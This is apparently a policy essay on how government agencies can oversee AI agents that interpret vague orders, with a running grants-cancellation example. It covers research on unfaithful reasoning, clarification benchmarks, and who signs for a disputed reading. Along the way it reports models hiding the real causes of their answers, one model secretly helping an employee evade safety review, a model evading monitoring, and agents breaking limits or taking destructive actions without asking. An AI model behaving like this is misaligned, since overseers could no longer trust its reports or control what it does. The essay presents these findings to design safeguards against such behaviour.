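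The standard way to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with an opening sentence saying that a Stanford professor favored a different option. When the model switched to the professor's option, they checked whether its reasoning was faithful. According to the review of earlier work in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models in such tests often use the hint without mentioning it and justify their answer afterward, and even recent reasoning models seldom reveal the hint.

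Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a model may mention a hint that had no effect. Its tests used three small models. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might influence the reasoning slightly at many points, and looks for that influence by having the model restart from different places in the text. Other researchers have cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys these methods, reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good result on exam questions would therefore not show that a memo about grants is faithful.

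The most encouraging evidence comes from a different kind of test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, with an explanation. A second model then guessed the first one's answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of profiles, and five models did the guessing.

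Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesser is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so at best the explanations corrected about a third of the guesser's errors. A model's own explanations also helped the guesser more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that other models lack.

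But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five guessers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would keep going and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to keep going and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A memo recording GPT-5.2's principle would have been clear and plausible, but it would have led a reader to predict the wrong choice in the second case. This may have been outright concealment of a social preference, but such concealment does not seem typical. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the person's education changed, but no more likely when sex or race changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to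 describe how they use the factors that matter most to the task. Those are the factors an official most needs to know about when an agent interprets an order.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks directly for the causes of a model's behavior. It finds a strange response, edits the prompt, runs each version 30 times and counts how often the strange behavior returns. One model misreported the range of numbers a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 runs. Renaming two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error to 1 in 30, so the names had evidently misled the model. In a case closer to government work, a model secretly helped an employee evade safety review and legal oversight, and the system traced this to a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A similar line might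 lead an agent to choose the harsher reading of an order and then write a memo that cites the grant terms instead.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

None of these experiments had an agent interpret an order and then carry it out, so their percentages do not apply to memos. The results still justify checking the reasons an agent gives in a memo.

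### Acting from the memo alone

One way to make the agent's private reasons matter less is to split the work between two agents. The first writes the memo and stops. The second, which has never seen the order, the first agent's reasoning or its standing instructions, draws up the list from the memo and the grant files. The first agent can then affect which grants are listed only through what it wrote down, whatever its reasons for choosing Reading A. Haryanto similarly asks for a planner that keeps no memory between steps, so that it cannot carry undeclared goals from one step to the next.

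This arrangement also tests the memo. If the first agent privately expected 90 cancellations and the second produces 130, either the memo is too vague or the first agent was using a criterion it left out of the memo. Comparing the lists would show which 40 grants to look at.

We don't know how well this would work. The nearest evidence is the guessing experiment by Mayne and colleagues, in which a second model given the explanation still made at least 63% of the errors it would have made without it. Those explanations covered single cases, so a memo that states a rule and works through a hard example should generalize better. A harder problem is that two agents may share an assumption that neither writes down, especially if they run on the same model. For example, both might take "our priorities" to include last week's speech. Using a model from a different developer for the second agent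 would reduce this risk, though developers train on much the same text.

### Changing the reading to see what happens

The other remedy uses the method of Karvonen and colleagues. Before any letters go out, someone replaces Reading A with Reading B in the memo, changes nothing else, and has the agent draw up the list again. The 250 disputed grants should go from safe to cancelled, while the 90 stay cancelled and the 860 stay safe. If 60 of the disputed grants were already on the list under Reading A, something other than the stated reading put them there.

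Repeated runs are necessary because a model's answers vary by chance. For their test items, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behavior only if the behavior's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved by 15 or less. An agency could adopt similar thresholds. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since a full investigation in their study, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about $1 to $2 in computing. Running 1,200 grants several times would cost more, but a sample from each of the three groups would probably be enough.

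The same technique can test the agent's choice of reading. Someone could delete the 30-day deadline from the order, or list B before A, and see whether the agent still picks A in about 22 of 30 runs. If reversing the list reduces that to 9, the argument about abstracts did not determine the agent's choice.

Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another model predict the effect of an edit more accurately than it could from the transcript alone. Training was more promising, since models that practiced on such experiments became better at predicting their own reactions, including in settings they had not practiced on. But training them to give open-ended explanations, which a memo needs, produced weak and mixed results.

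Edits can test only the causes that somebody thinks of. Karvonen and colleagues warn that, even after their experiments, many of their own system's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An agent could also pass both checks with a poor reading, because the checks show only whether its actions follow from the memo. An official would do better to judge the stated reason as an argument than to trust it as an account of what caused the agent's choice. If applicants did write 212 of the abstracts before the list existed, that counts in favor of Reading A, whatever made the agent mention it.

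## Deciding when the agent must ask before acting

In the sample memo, the agent asked whether an abstract's failure to mention the point at issue counts against a grant, and it held 250 letters until someone answered. Holding letters delays the work, and officials who are asked about every doubt will soon stop reading the questions. The clarification duty therefore needs a rule for which doubts the agent must raise with an official and which it can settle alone and note in the memo.

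### The rule, with figures

The agent should ask when

chance that its preferred reading is wrong × cost of acting on it wrongly > cost of asking

This is ordinary decision theory. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal agent in much the same terms and names three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the human, it delays the work, and people lose trust in an agent that asks too much. The paper leaves the full calculation for later research.

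The grants order shows how to weigh this choice, using invented figures. Suppose that the agent, unlike the one that wrote the sample memo, favors Reading B and puts the chance that the agency head meant it at 60%. If it acts on Reading B and she meant Reading A, the agency will have wrongly cancelled 250 grants, and restoring them at $20,000 each will cost $5 million. With a 40% chance of that error, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million, while a question costs about $2,000 in officials' time. The agent should therefore ask, and skipping the question would make sense only if it were more than 99.96% sure of Reading B.

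The same agent is unsure which of two letter formats to use. Choosing the wrong one would cost $500 in corrected letters. Asking a question would cost more than that, so asking isn't worthwhile even if the agent is certain to choose wrongly. It picks a format, logs the choice and carries on.

This version of the rule assumes that the answer will be right. If the official mistakenly confirmed Reading B one time in ten when the agency head had meant A, the question would save an expected $1.8 million instead of $2 million. That difference hardly matters here, but in a closer case the risk of a careless answer could mean the question is not worth asking.

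While the agent waits for an answer, the silent abstracts give it no reason to delay the 90 cancellation letters that both readings require. It should hold the other 250, even though it thinks Reading B is more likely, because the agency can cancel a grant next week more easily than it can restore one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that an agent can keep looking for the answer after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the human gets to it. In the grants case, the missing file on the similar order from six years ago might turn up.

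### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of error, and models tend to be overconfident. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tests a similar threshold, mainly in simulation and with a stronger model giving the help. The method's success depended on how well the agent's confidence matched its results.

Bad calibration does little harm when $5 million is at stake, because even an agent that was wrongly 99% sure of Reading B would expect to lose $50,000 by acting on it, and so would still ask. It does more harm when the stakes are moderate. Suppose a doubt affects one grant, with $20,000 at stake. An agent that is 95% sure expects to lose $1,000, which is less than the $2,000 cost of asking, so it doesn't ask. If agents claiming that much confidence are right only 70% of the time, the real expected loss is $6,000, three times the cost of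 asking.

Estimating confidence from repeated runs, as the sample memo does, has a different problem. An agent that reaches the same reading in 30 runs out of 30 would put its chance of error at zero and never ask, whatever the stakes. But 30 matching runs are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 10%. An agency could set a minimum doubt, such as 1%, that no number of runs can reduce. The agent would then have to ask about any choice with more than $200,000 at stake.

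Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. The $20,000 might cover paperwork and back pay, but not a researcher who has left the field or an exhibition that never opened. McMahon held that the humanities cancellations violated the First Amendment, and putting a dollar figure on that violation would not make the calculation more useful. The agency also has an incentive to skew the numbers, because it pays for asking while the grant holders bear most of the loss.

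Small expected losses can also add up when the agent applies the rule to each step separately. Suppose the agent suspends payments one grant at a time, and reversing a suspension costs $4,000. At a 40% chance of error, each suspension has an expected loss of $1,600, which is less than the cost of a question, so the agent never asks. After 250 suspensions, the expected loss is $400,000. The agent should instead apply the rule to its reading of the directive, as in the memo, and keep a running total of the expected losses it has accepted on any doubt that a single answer would settle.

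### Fixed lists of actions

An agency could avoid much of this arithmetic by listing the actions that the agent must always ask about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, combines such a list with two other triggers. Its agent escalates if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, if the agent's chance of success falls below a threshold, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit.

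A list of cases in which the agent must ask is easy to write and audit, and it works even when the agent's confidence is unreliable. A confidence threshold is less useful because it ignores the stakes. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that was 60% sure of a letter's format would have to ask, even if a mistake would cost only $500.

Lists of actions that require asking have flaws too. If a list included "send a cancellation letter," the agent would ask even about the 90 grants on which both readings agree. A list of irreversible actions would have missed the humanities case, where ChatGPT only sorted grants and people sent the letters. To catch such cases, the list must include handing over any classification that officials will use to change someone's rights or money.

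Experimental evidence supports taking at least part of the decision about when to ask away from the agent. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. The agents acted almost as often when the damage would reach shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that the operating system block the most destructive commands until someone other than the agent confirms them.

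Freestone (2026) makes a stricter proposal in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre. Freestone argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines because it is ambiguous and relies on context the machine may lack. Armies have long had this problem with people, so they standardize orders and make radio operators repeat them. A vague order helped cause the charge of the Light Brigade. Freestone would restrict agents to low-stakes work and require a human to approve any output that may lead to action outside the system. The paper presents Freestone's views, not the Army's policy. An agency that followed it would use an agent only to summarize the grants.

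Freestone also recommends "back briefing", in which the agent restates the order in its own words before carrying it out, and treats this or a round of clarifying questions as a minimum safeguard, though either slows the work. Back briefing has an advantage over the rule and the list because it doesn't require the agent to notice any doubt. If the agent reports, "I will cancel 340 grants, including 250 whose abstracts name no priority," the agency head may see the problem even though the agent did not.

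For a government agency, it seems best to combine a short list with a calculation. The list would cover actions that affect rights or are very hard to undo, and the agent would have to ask whenever it had real doubt about one of these, regardless of the burden. For all other actions, the agent would calculate whether asking is worth the burden.

### Measuring how ambiguous an order is

Both the list and the rule need some way to tell a real doubt from a trivial one. The most developed method comes from He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They treat ambiguity as disagreement among reasonable interpreters. Several interpreters judge whether a piece of behavior complies with a rule, and the researchers calculate the entropy of their verdicts:

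D = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. For a yes-or-no question, with logarithms in base 2, D is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. If 11 of 12 interpreters agree, D is about 0.41.

He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models. In a first pass, five open models judged whether chatbot replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two of those, including one about acting "solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%.

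The researchers then tried two remedies on 5,000 conversations. The first was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 strategies modeled on the principles judges use to read statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following its broad purpose, and tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. On all five, the models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when given no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

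The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model played 12 interpreters, each following a different strategy, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the smaller model offered ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for straying from the original text. They worked on the five rules that these 12 interpreters disagreed about most, none of which had been in the first experiment. Average disagreement per rule ranged from 0.265 to 0.413 before the rewriting and from 0.016 to 0.096 after it. For example, "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its score dropped from 0.413 to 0.033. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial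 change of meaning in the revisions that the researchers selected.

These effects are large, but some of the agreement may come from conversations where the rules were irrelevant. Two of the revisions changed a duty to respect certain rights into a duty not to violate them. Most conversations have nothing to do with privacy or religious freedom. Interpreters could disagree about whether a reply about cooking "respects" those rights, but it plainly doesn't violate them. He and colleagues also acknowledge that interpreters can apply a rule consistently without following its author's intent. Rewriting the grants order as "cancel every grant whose abstract names no priority" would bring the interpreters close to perfect agreement, but the agency head might be appalled by which grants were canceled.

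An agent should not rewrite her order, but it could ask her whether she meant the clearer wording. Measuring disagreement among interpreters could also help the agent find ambiguities. Twelve interpreters could judge all 1,200 grants in 14,400 quick judgments, and the split verdicts should cluster in the 250 grants whose abstracts don't address the question, even if nobody had thought about abstracts before. The score measures how far the wording permits disagreement, so an even split would not mean a 50% chance that she meant Reading B. To judge what she meant, the agent would still need evidence about her.

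All five models leaned toward broad readings when they had no strategy to follow. The effect on the grants is hard to predict, because a broad reading of "priorities" spares grants while a broad reading of "do not serve" cancels them.

### Whether agents notice what they don't know

An agent can apply the rule only to doubts it notices, and recent experiments suggest that agents miss many. The largest of these, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), made six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks. In these versions, the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent may do were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version through four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for a total of 20,160 runs.

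| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the goal, the agents mostly failed to finish, which someone would notice. They finished as often as usual when the instructions left out the limits, but they nearly always broke those limits. This test is a little harsh, since an agent can't be expected to obey a limit that nobody has mentioned. But the agents still broke the limits in more than half of the runs where the instructions mentioned them ambiguously.

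Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 percentage points when the instructions omitted the goal, but by only 3.2 points when they omitted the limits, because agents seldom asked about limits. For a government agency, the limits are the statute, the terms of the grants and the Constitution. The agency should supply these with the order rather than wait for the agent to ask.

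Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness. Their agents asked more often as the target became less clear, for example when the instruction said "the old one" and several files fitted, but did not reliably ask more as the purpose became vaguer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose to 63.1% as the purpose grew less clear, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. They suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something definite to ask about, whereas a vague purpose does not. "Do not serve our priorities" is similarly vague. If they are right, writing out the candidate readings for the memo should help the agent ask, because it turns a vague purpose into a choice between specific readings.

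The agents did badly when they guessed the target. Of the runs in which they acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest. These agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, and several of the models were small ones from 2025, so newer systems may do better.

The software around the model, called a harness, also affects how often an agent asks questions. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% in an independent one called OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness made asking an obvious option. In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. An agency that buys an agent should therefore test the whole product, since a model's results in one harness may not hold in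 another.

### Whether the questions help

Pu and colleagues removed key details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about them. The user's answers helped but did not make up for everything that was missing. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5, given three attempts at each task, solved 47% of the incomplete tasks without asking and 78% when it could ask, compared with 100% when it had the full instructions.

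Asking more questions did not always help more. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on that benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Both improved by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. When a model graded the questions, the most common fault was poor quality, often because the agent had packed several questions into one.

This study's setup favors asking, because its simulated user always knew the missing detail, whereas an agency head may never have considered the point. Pu and colleagues also deliberately excluded instructions that have several valid meanings but no missing information, which is the situation a vague directive creates.

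Agents can also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 incomplete office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. An agent that asked about silent abstracts halfway through the mailing would already have sent about 170 letters.

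Instructing a model to ask for clarification does not seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which mostly teaches models to answer and gives them little practice in deciding when to ask. Li and colleagues propose training with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer and the other on whether the query was ambiguous.

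An official will answer a question like "Could you clarify the criteria?" with "use your judgment". A better question would be, "Does a grant fail if its abstract names no priority? 250 cancellations depend on the answer."

An agency could score its agents on this before deploying them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of the gaps that its questions fill:

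Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has three gaps. An agent that asks four questions, two of which each fill a different gap, scores 0.57. An agent that asks fifty questions, three of which each fill a different gap, scores 0.11. But the formula counts every gap equally, so an agency would have to add weights to make the silent abstracts count for more than the letter format.

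### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both treat asking for clarification as a matter of judgment. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* let a model ask when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences or when the task is too ambiguous to complete with reasonable confidence. Otherwise, they generally favor a useful attempt with the assumptions stated. This approach is close to the decision rule, but without the numbers.

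The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more specific about long tasks that the model carries out alone. It warns that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time, and encourages Claude to find ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. It also calls for special caution about destructive actions, and says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested fell well short of this guidance, though the Claude model among them was released before this version of the constitution.

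Neither document sets a threshold for when a model must ask, and neither was written for public agencies. Under both, the organization that deploys a model can adjust much of its default behavior, so an agency could add its own list of actions that require asking and decide how much weight to give the burden of asking. The experiments suggest, however, that the model may not follow these rules.

### Asking as obstruction

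In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, produced a *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for people living under enemy control. Much of it concerns damaging machinery, but it also tells managers to slow down an office by demanding written orders, pretending to misunderstand them, asking endless questions about them and quibbling. In meetings, managers were to haggle over precise wording and refer everything to committees.

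A badly designed clarification duty would produce most of this even if nobody intended sabotage, and it could also help a saboteur. An official who disliked the grants order could configure the agent to query every word of it, and each question would look conscientious. Elected leaders are entitled to have lawful orders carried out promptly, and a new administration that already distrusts its staff would see a stream of questions as resistance.

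Even sincere questions can overwhelm the people who answer them. If 30 agents each ask eight questions a day and each answer takes 15 minutes, answering them takes 60 hours of work a day. Each question therefore also delays the other agents in the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models many agents sharing one person's attention and finds that giving agents more work they can do independently may increase the demand on that person. An agent that has other work to do while it waits loses little by asking, so it asks sooner.

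An agency can easily reduce an agent's questions by telling it to interrupt people less. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent asked 266 questions across 300 runs when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, 186 when they didn't describe the user, and 124 when they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. A short note about a busy executive therefore cut the questions by a third compared with no description. Between the available user and the busy executive, the benefit from asking fell from 25.6 percentage points of task progress to 16.7. The agent dropped the less valuable questions first, as it should, but they still had some value. An impatient official could weaken the agent's duty to ask in the same way, without formally repealing it. The agency should therefore set out in a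 written policy how much weight the agent gives to the burden of interrupting officials, apply the same weight to every directive, and record any change to the agent's instructions.

The rule screens out most quibbles, since nothing is at stake in a question about wording that would not change any action. It helps to require the agent to state the competing readings and how many actions depend on the answer. The agent should send related questions together and apply each answer to every case it covers. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the question should go to someone with the authority to decide it while the agent continues the undisputed work. For the grants order, the agent would ask one question about abstracts, with 90 letters already mailed. Asking separately about each of the 250 grants would closely resemble the sabotage tactics the OSS recommended.

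## Sending a disputed reading to an official who answers for it

The agent in the sample memo has asked the agency head's chief of staff whether a silent abstract counts against a grant, and nobody has replied. Suppose a university that holds one of the 250 disputed grants writes to object. Someone has to settle the reading, but questions about what the agency head wanted and questions about what the law allows should go to different people, even though both may arrive in the same email.

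### Who could settle it

The agency head issued the order, so she has the best claim to decide what it means. Within the law and the grant terms, she can adopt Reading A, Reading B or something else, even if she decides on the spot. But while the order stays vague, she can take credit for 340 cancellations with one audience and blame the computer with another. A signed answer would prevent this, which is a good reason to require one, but also a reason she may be slow to give it. Her chief of staff can pass on her answer but cannot supply a different one unless she delegates that authority.

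A program manager knows the grants best. He can explain that the archive project is really a study of flooding, and he may remember the similar order from six years ago. But he has only the authority delegated to him in writing. He also probably chose many of the 250 projects and would like to save them, though he may instead want to please the agency head to get a promotion. The agent should get facts from him and leave the decision to someone else.

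Agency counsel know the statute, the grant terms and the agency's record in court. They usually advise while the agency head decides, though few heads will sign something their general counsel considers illegal. Lawyers gain mainly by avoiding lawsuits, so they tend to prefer whichever reading is easier to defend. They are the right people to rule out an unlawful reading, but choosing between two lawful readings is a policy decision that they have no special claim to make.

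The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department, can settle legal questions for the whole executive branch. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the President can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this authority to the Attorney General, who delegates it to OLC. OLC's lawyers mostly take questions from agency heads and general counsels. They could decide whether the First Amendment lets an agency cancel grants for their viewpoint, and agencies would follow the answer unless a court disagreed, but they would have little to add about abstracts. OLC works for an Attorney General whom the President can dismiss, which gives it a reason to favor presidential power. However, an opinion that no judge would take seriously is of limited use to the agency that requested it.

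An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can demand documents, investigate and report to Congress, but cannot tell the agency what an order means. The Inspector General Act of 1978 bars agencies from giving these offices responsibility for running programs. This makes sense because an inspector general who had chosen Reading B could hardly audit the results. The office builds its reputation by finding fault, so it would be a good reader of memos. But its independence has limits, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to examine classified systems, but warns that the agencies might capture it.

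For the grants, the agency head or her delegate should choose the reading after program staff have supplied the facts and counsel have ruled out any unlawful readings.

### Whether the agency may leave it to the agent

The agency could instead let the agent's choice stand. American courts generally presume that an official who receives a power from Congress may delegate it to a subordinate, but they do not extend that presumption to outsiders. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a Federal Communications Commission rule that left part of a decision about telephone competition to state regulators. The judges accepted that an agency may get facts and advice from outsiders if it makes the decision itself. They worried that the public cannot tell whom to hold accountable when an agency hands its power to someone outside it.

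There is no known ruling on whether an AI agent is more like a subordinate or an outsider. Nobody can discipline it as they could a subordinate, but it is not quite an outsider either, even though a private company usually built the model. The agency can still rely on the distinction between advice and decision. The agent may collect the abstracts, draft both readings and recommend one. If the agency head adopts Reading A and the agent applies it to 1,200 grants, she has made the decision, but it is hard to name anyone who made it if nobody at the agency knew that there were two readings.

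Junior staff have always settled small ambiguities without a signature, and nobody calls that unlawful delegation. The duty to send a reading to an official therefore covers only disputed readings. The agent can choose its own letter format, for example.

Some other countries have clearer rules. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. An automated choice between Readings A and B would fail that test. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer who had relied on a computer-generated letter about a tax debt lost on appeal. Two of the three federal judges held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

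In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, raises the same problem at the top of government. The Supreme Court has recognized that the President must perform some acts personally, and the Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that only the President may decide whether to approve a bill. DiNapoli asks, without answering, whether a President who habitually deferred to a model would be abdicating his responsibilities, and whether AI agents that replaced Cabinet members would count as "Officers of the United States", a constitutional category with its own appointment rules.

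The White House's rules for federal AI require human accountability but do not require anyone to sign for a reading of a directive. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires agencies to provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to each high-impact use, with a fail-safe where practicable. Before an agency deploys such a system, a reviewer who took no part in developing the system must examine an impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find it striking that the Trump administration kept this requirement from the Biden administration's version.

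But the signature covers the system as a whole, so an official could sign for a grants agent in January and nobody would need to sign for Reading B in March. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations, and the rules exempt small pilots. The rules may not cover a grants agent at all, because the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes loans, public housing and benefits, but not grants. Finally, M-25-21 does not change officials' existing authority, so the person who signs for the risk does not gain the power to interpret the agency head's order.

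### How civil servants and soldiers pass a doubt upward

Britain has the most formal procedure. The permanent secretary, the top civil servant in a department, is also its accounting officer and answers directly to Parliament for its spending. She checks significant proposals for regularity (a legal basis and the necessary authority from Parliament and the Treasury), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails, she first tries to resolve the problem with the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, she asks for a formal written direction, as set out in the government's guidance on *Ministerial Directions*. She then carries out the policy, and the minister answers for it. Since 2011 the government has presumed that it will publish these directions.

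When a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer sends it to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and of the committee that oversees the department, and explains why it is confidential and when she expects that to change, according to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The public may not learn that the direction exists. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records that the Treasury, when asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, replied that it does not publish such information.

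Ministerial directions are rare. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 55 between 1990 and early 2015, or about two a year. Ministers issued 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade (Institute for Government, 2021). They issued no more than nine in any other year from 1990 to 2022.

In one of the better-known exchanges, in April 2022, Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary at the Home Office, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he lacked the evidence to show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough others to be good value for money. Within days she directed him to proceed, and the government published both letters. The exchange didn't stop the policy, but it showed Parliament whose judgment the spending rested on. It also protected Rycroft. Peter Riddell, while he was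 head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction protects permanent secretaries when they appear before a parliamentary committee.

The procedure was designed for cases where a minister's wishes are clear but the plan looks unwise, so it does not deal directly with vague orders. The Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance* sends British officials who are simply unsure to their own finance team and their sponsoring department's team, which may then ask the Treasury. The Treasury has also had to explain its own wording. In April 2026 it told accounting officers how to interpret the phrase "novel, contentious or repercussive" in *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026).

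Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act requires an official who doubts that an order is lawful to tell her immediate superior without delay. If he upholds the order and she still has doubts, she must go to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, she must carry it out, and the law frees her from personal responsibility. She can demand the confirmation in writing. Confirmation does not cover conduct that violates human dignity or that she can recognize as a crime or a regulatory offense. When delay would be dangerous and the higher superior cannot decide in time, she may have to act at once, with the same protection and exceptions.

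Armies check that subordinates understand an order before considering whether it is lawful. In US Army doctrine, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief as soon as they receive an order, describing the commander's intent and their own tasks as they understand them. Later, they give a back brief explaining how they plan to carry the order out. Freestone wants agents to give back briefs too. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, troops should not interpret an order as implied permission to break the law of war when another reading is reasonably available.

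### What carries over to an agent

An agent can follow most of this procedure. It can state its doubt in writing, send it to a particular person, wait for an answer and go one level up if the answer does not resolve the doubt. A confirmation brief also suits it well, since restating the order takes almost no effort. The army's rule of interpretation would help with presidential orders, many of which tell agencies to stay within the law. If an order has one plainly lawful reading and one doubtful one, the agent should not assume that the President wanted the doubtful one.

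An accounting officer asks for a direction because otherwise she will have to defend the spending herself, and a German official objects partly to escape liability. An AI agent has no career or savings to protect, so it lacks these motives. *Law-Following AI* shows the consequences with a hypothetical prison warden who forges a doctor's note. The pharmacist then withholds a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute, and if the state were also immune, he would have no remedy.

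Liability already restrains officials less than it restrains private citizens, because officials often have legal immunity and their employers often pay the damages. It may restrain AI agents even less. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the scholars present disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

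An agency therefore can't rely on the agent's prudence. The system that sends the letters should reject any batch that depends on a disputed reading unless an official has signed an answer. The signature also identifies an official whom grant holders, congressional committees and judges can question, even if immunity protects that official from paying damages.

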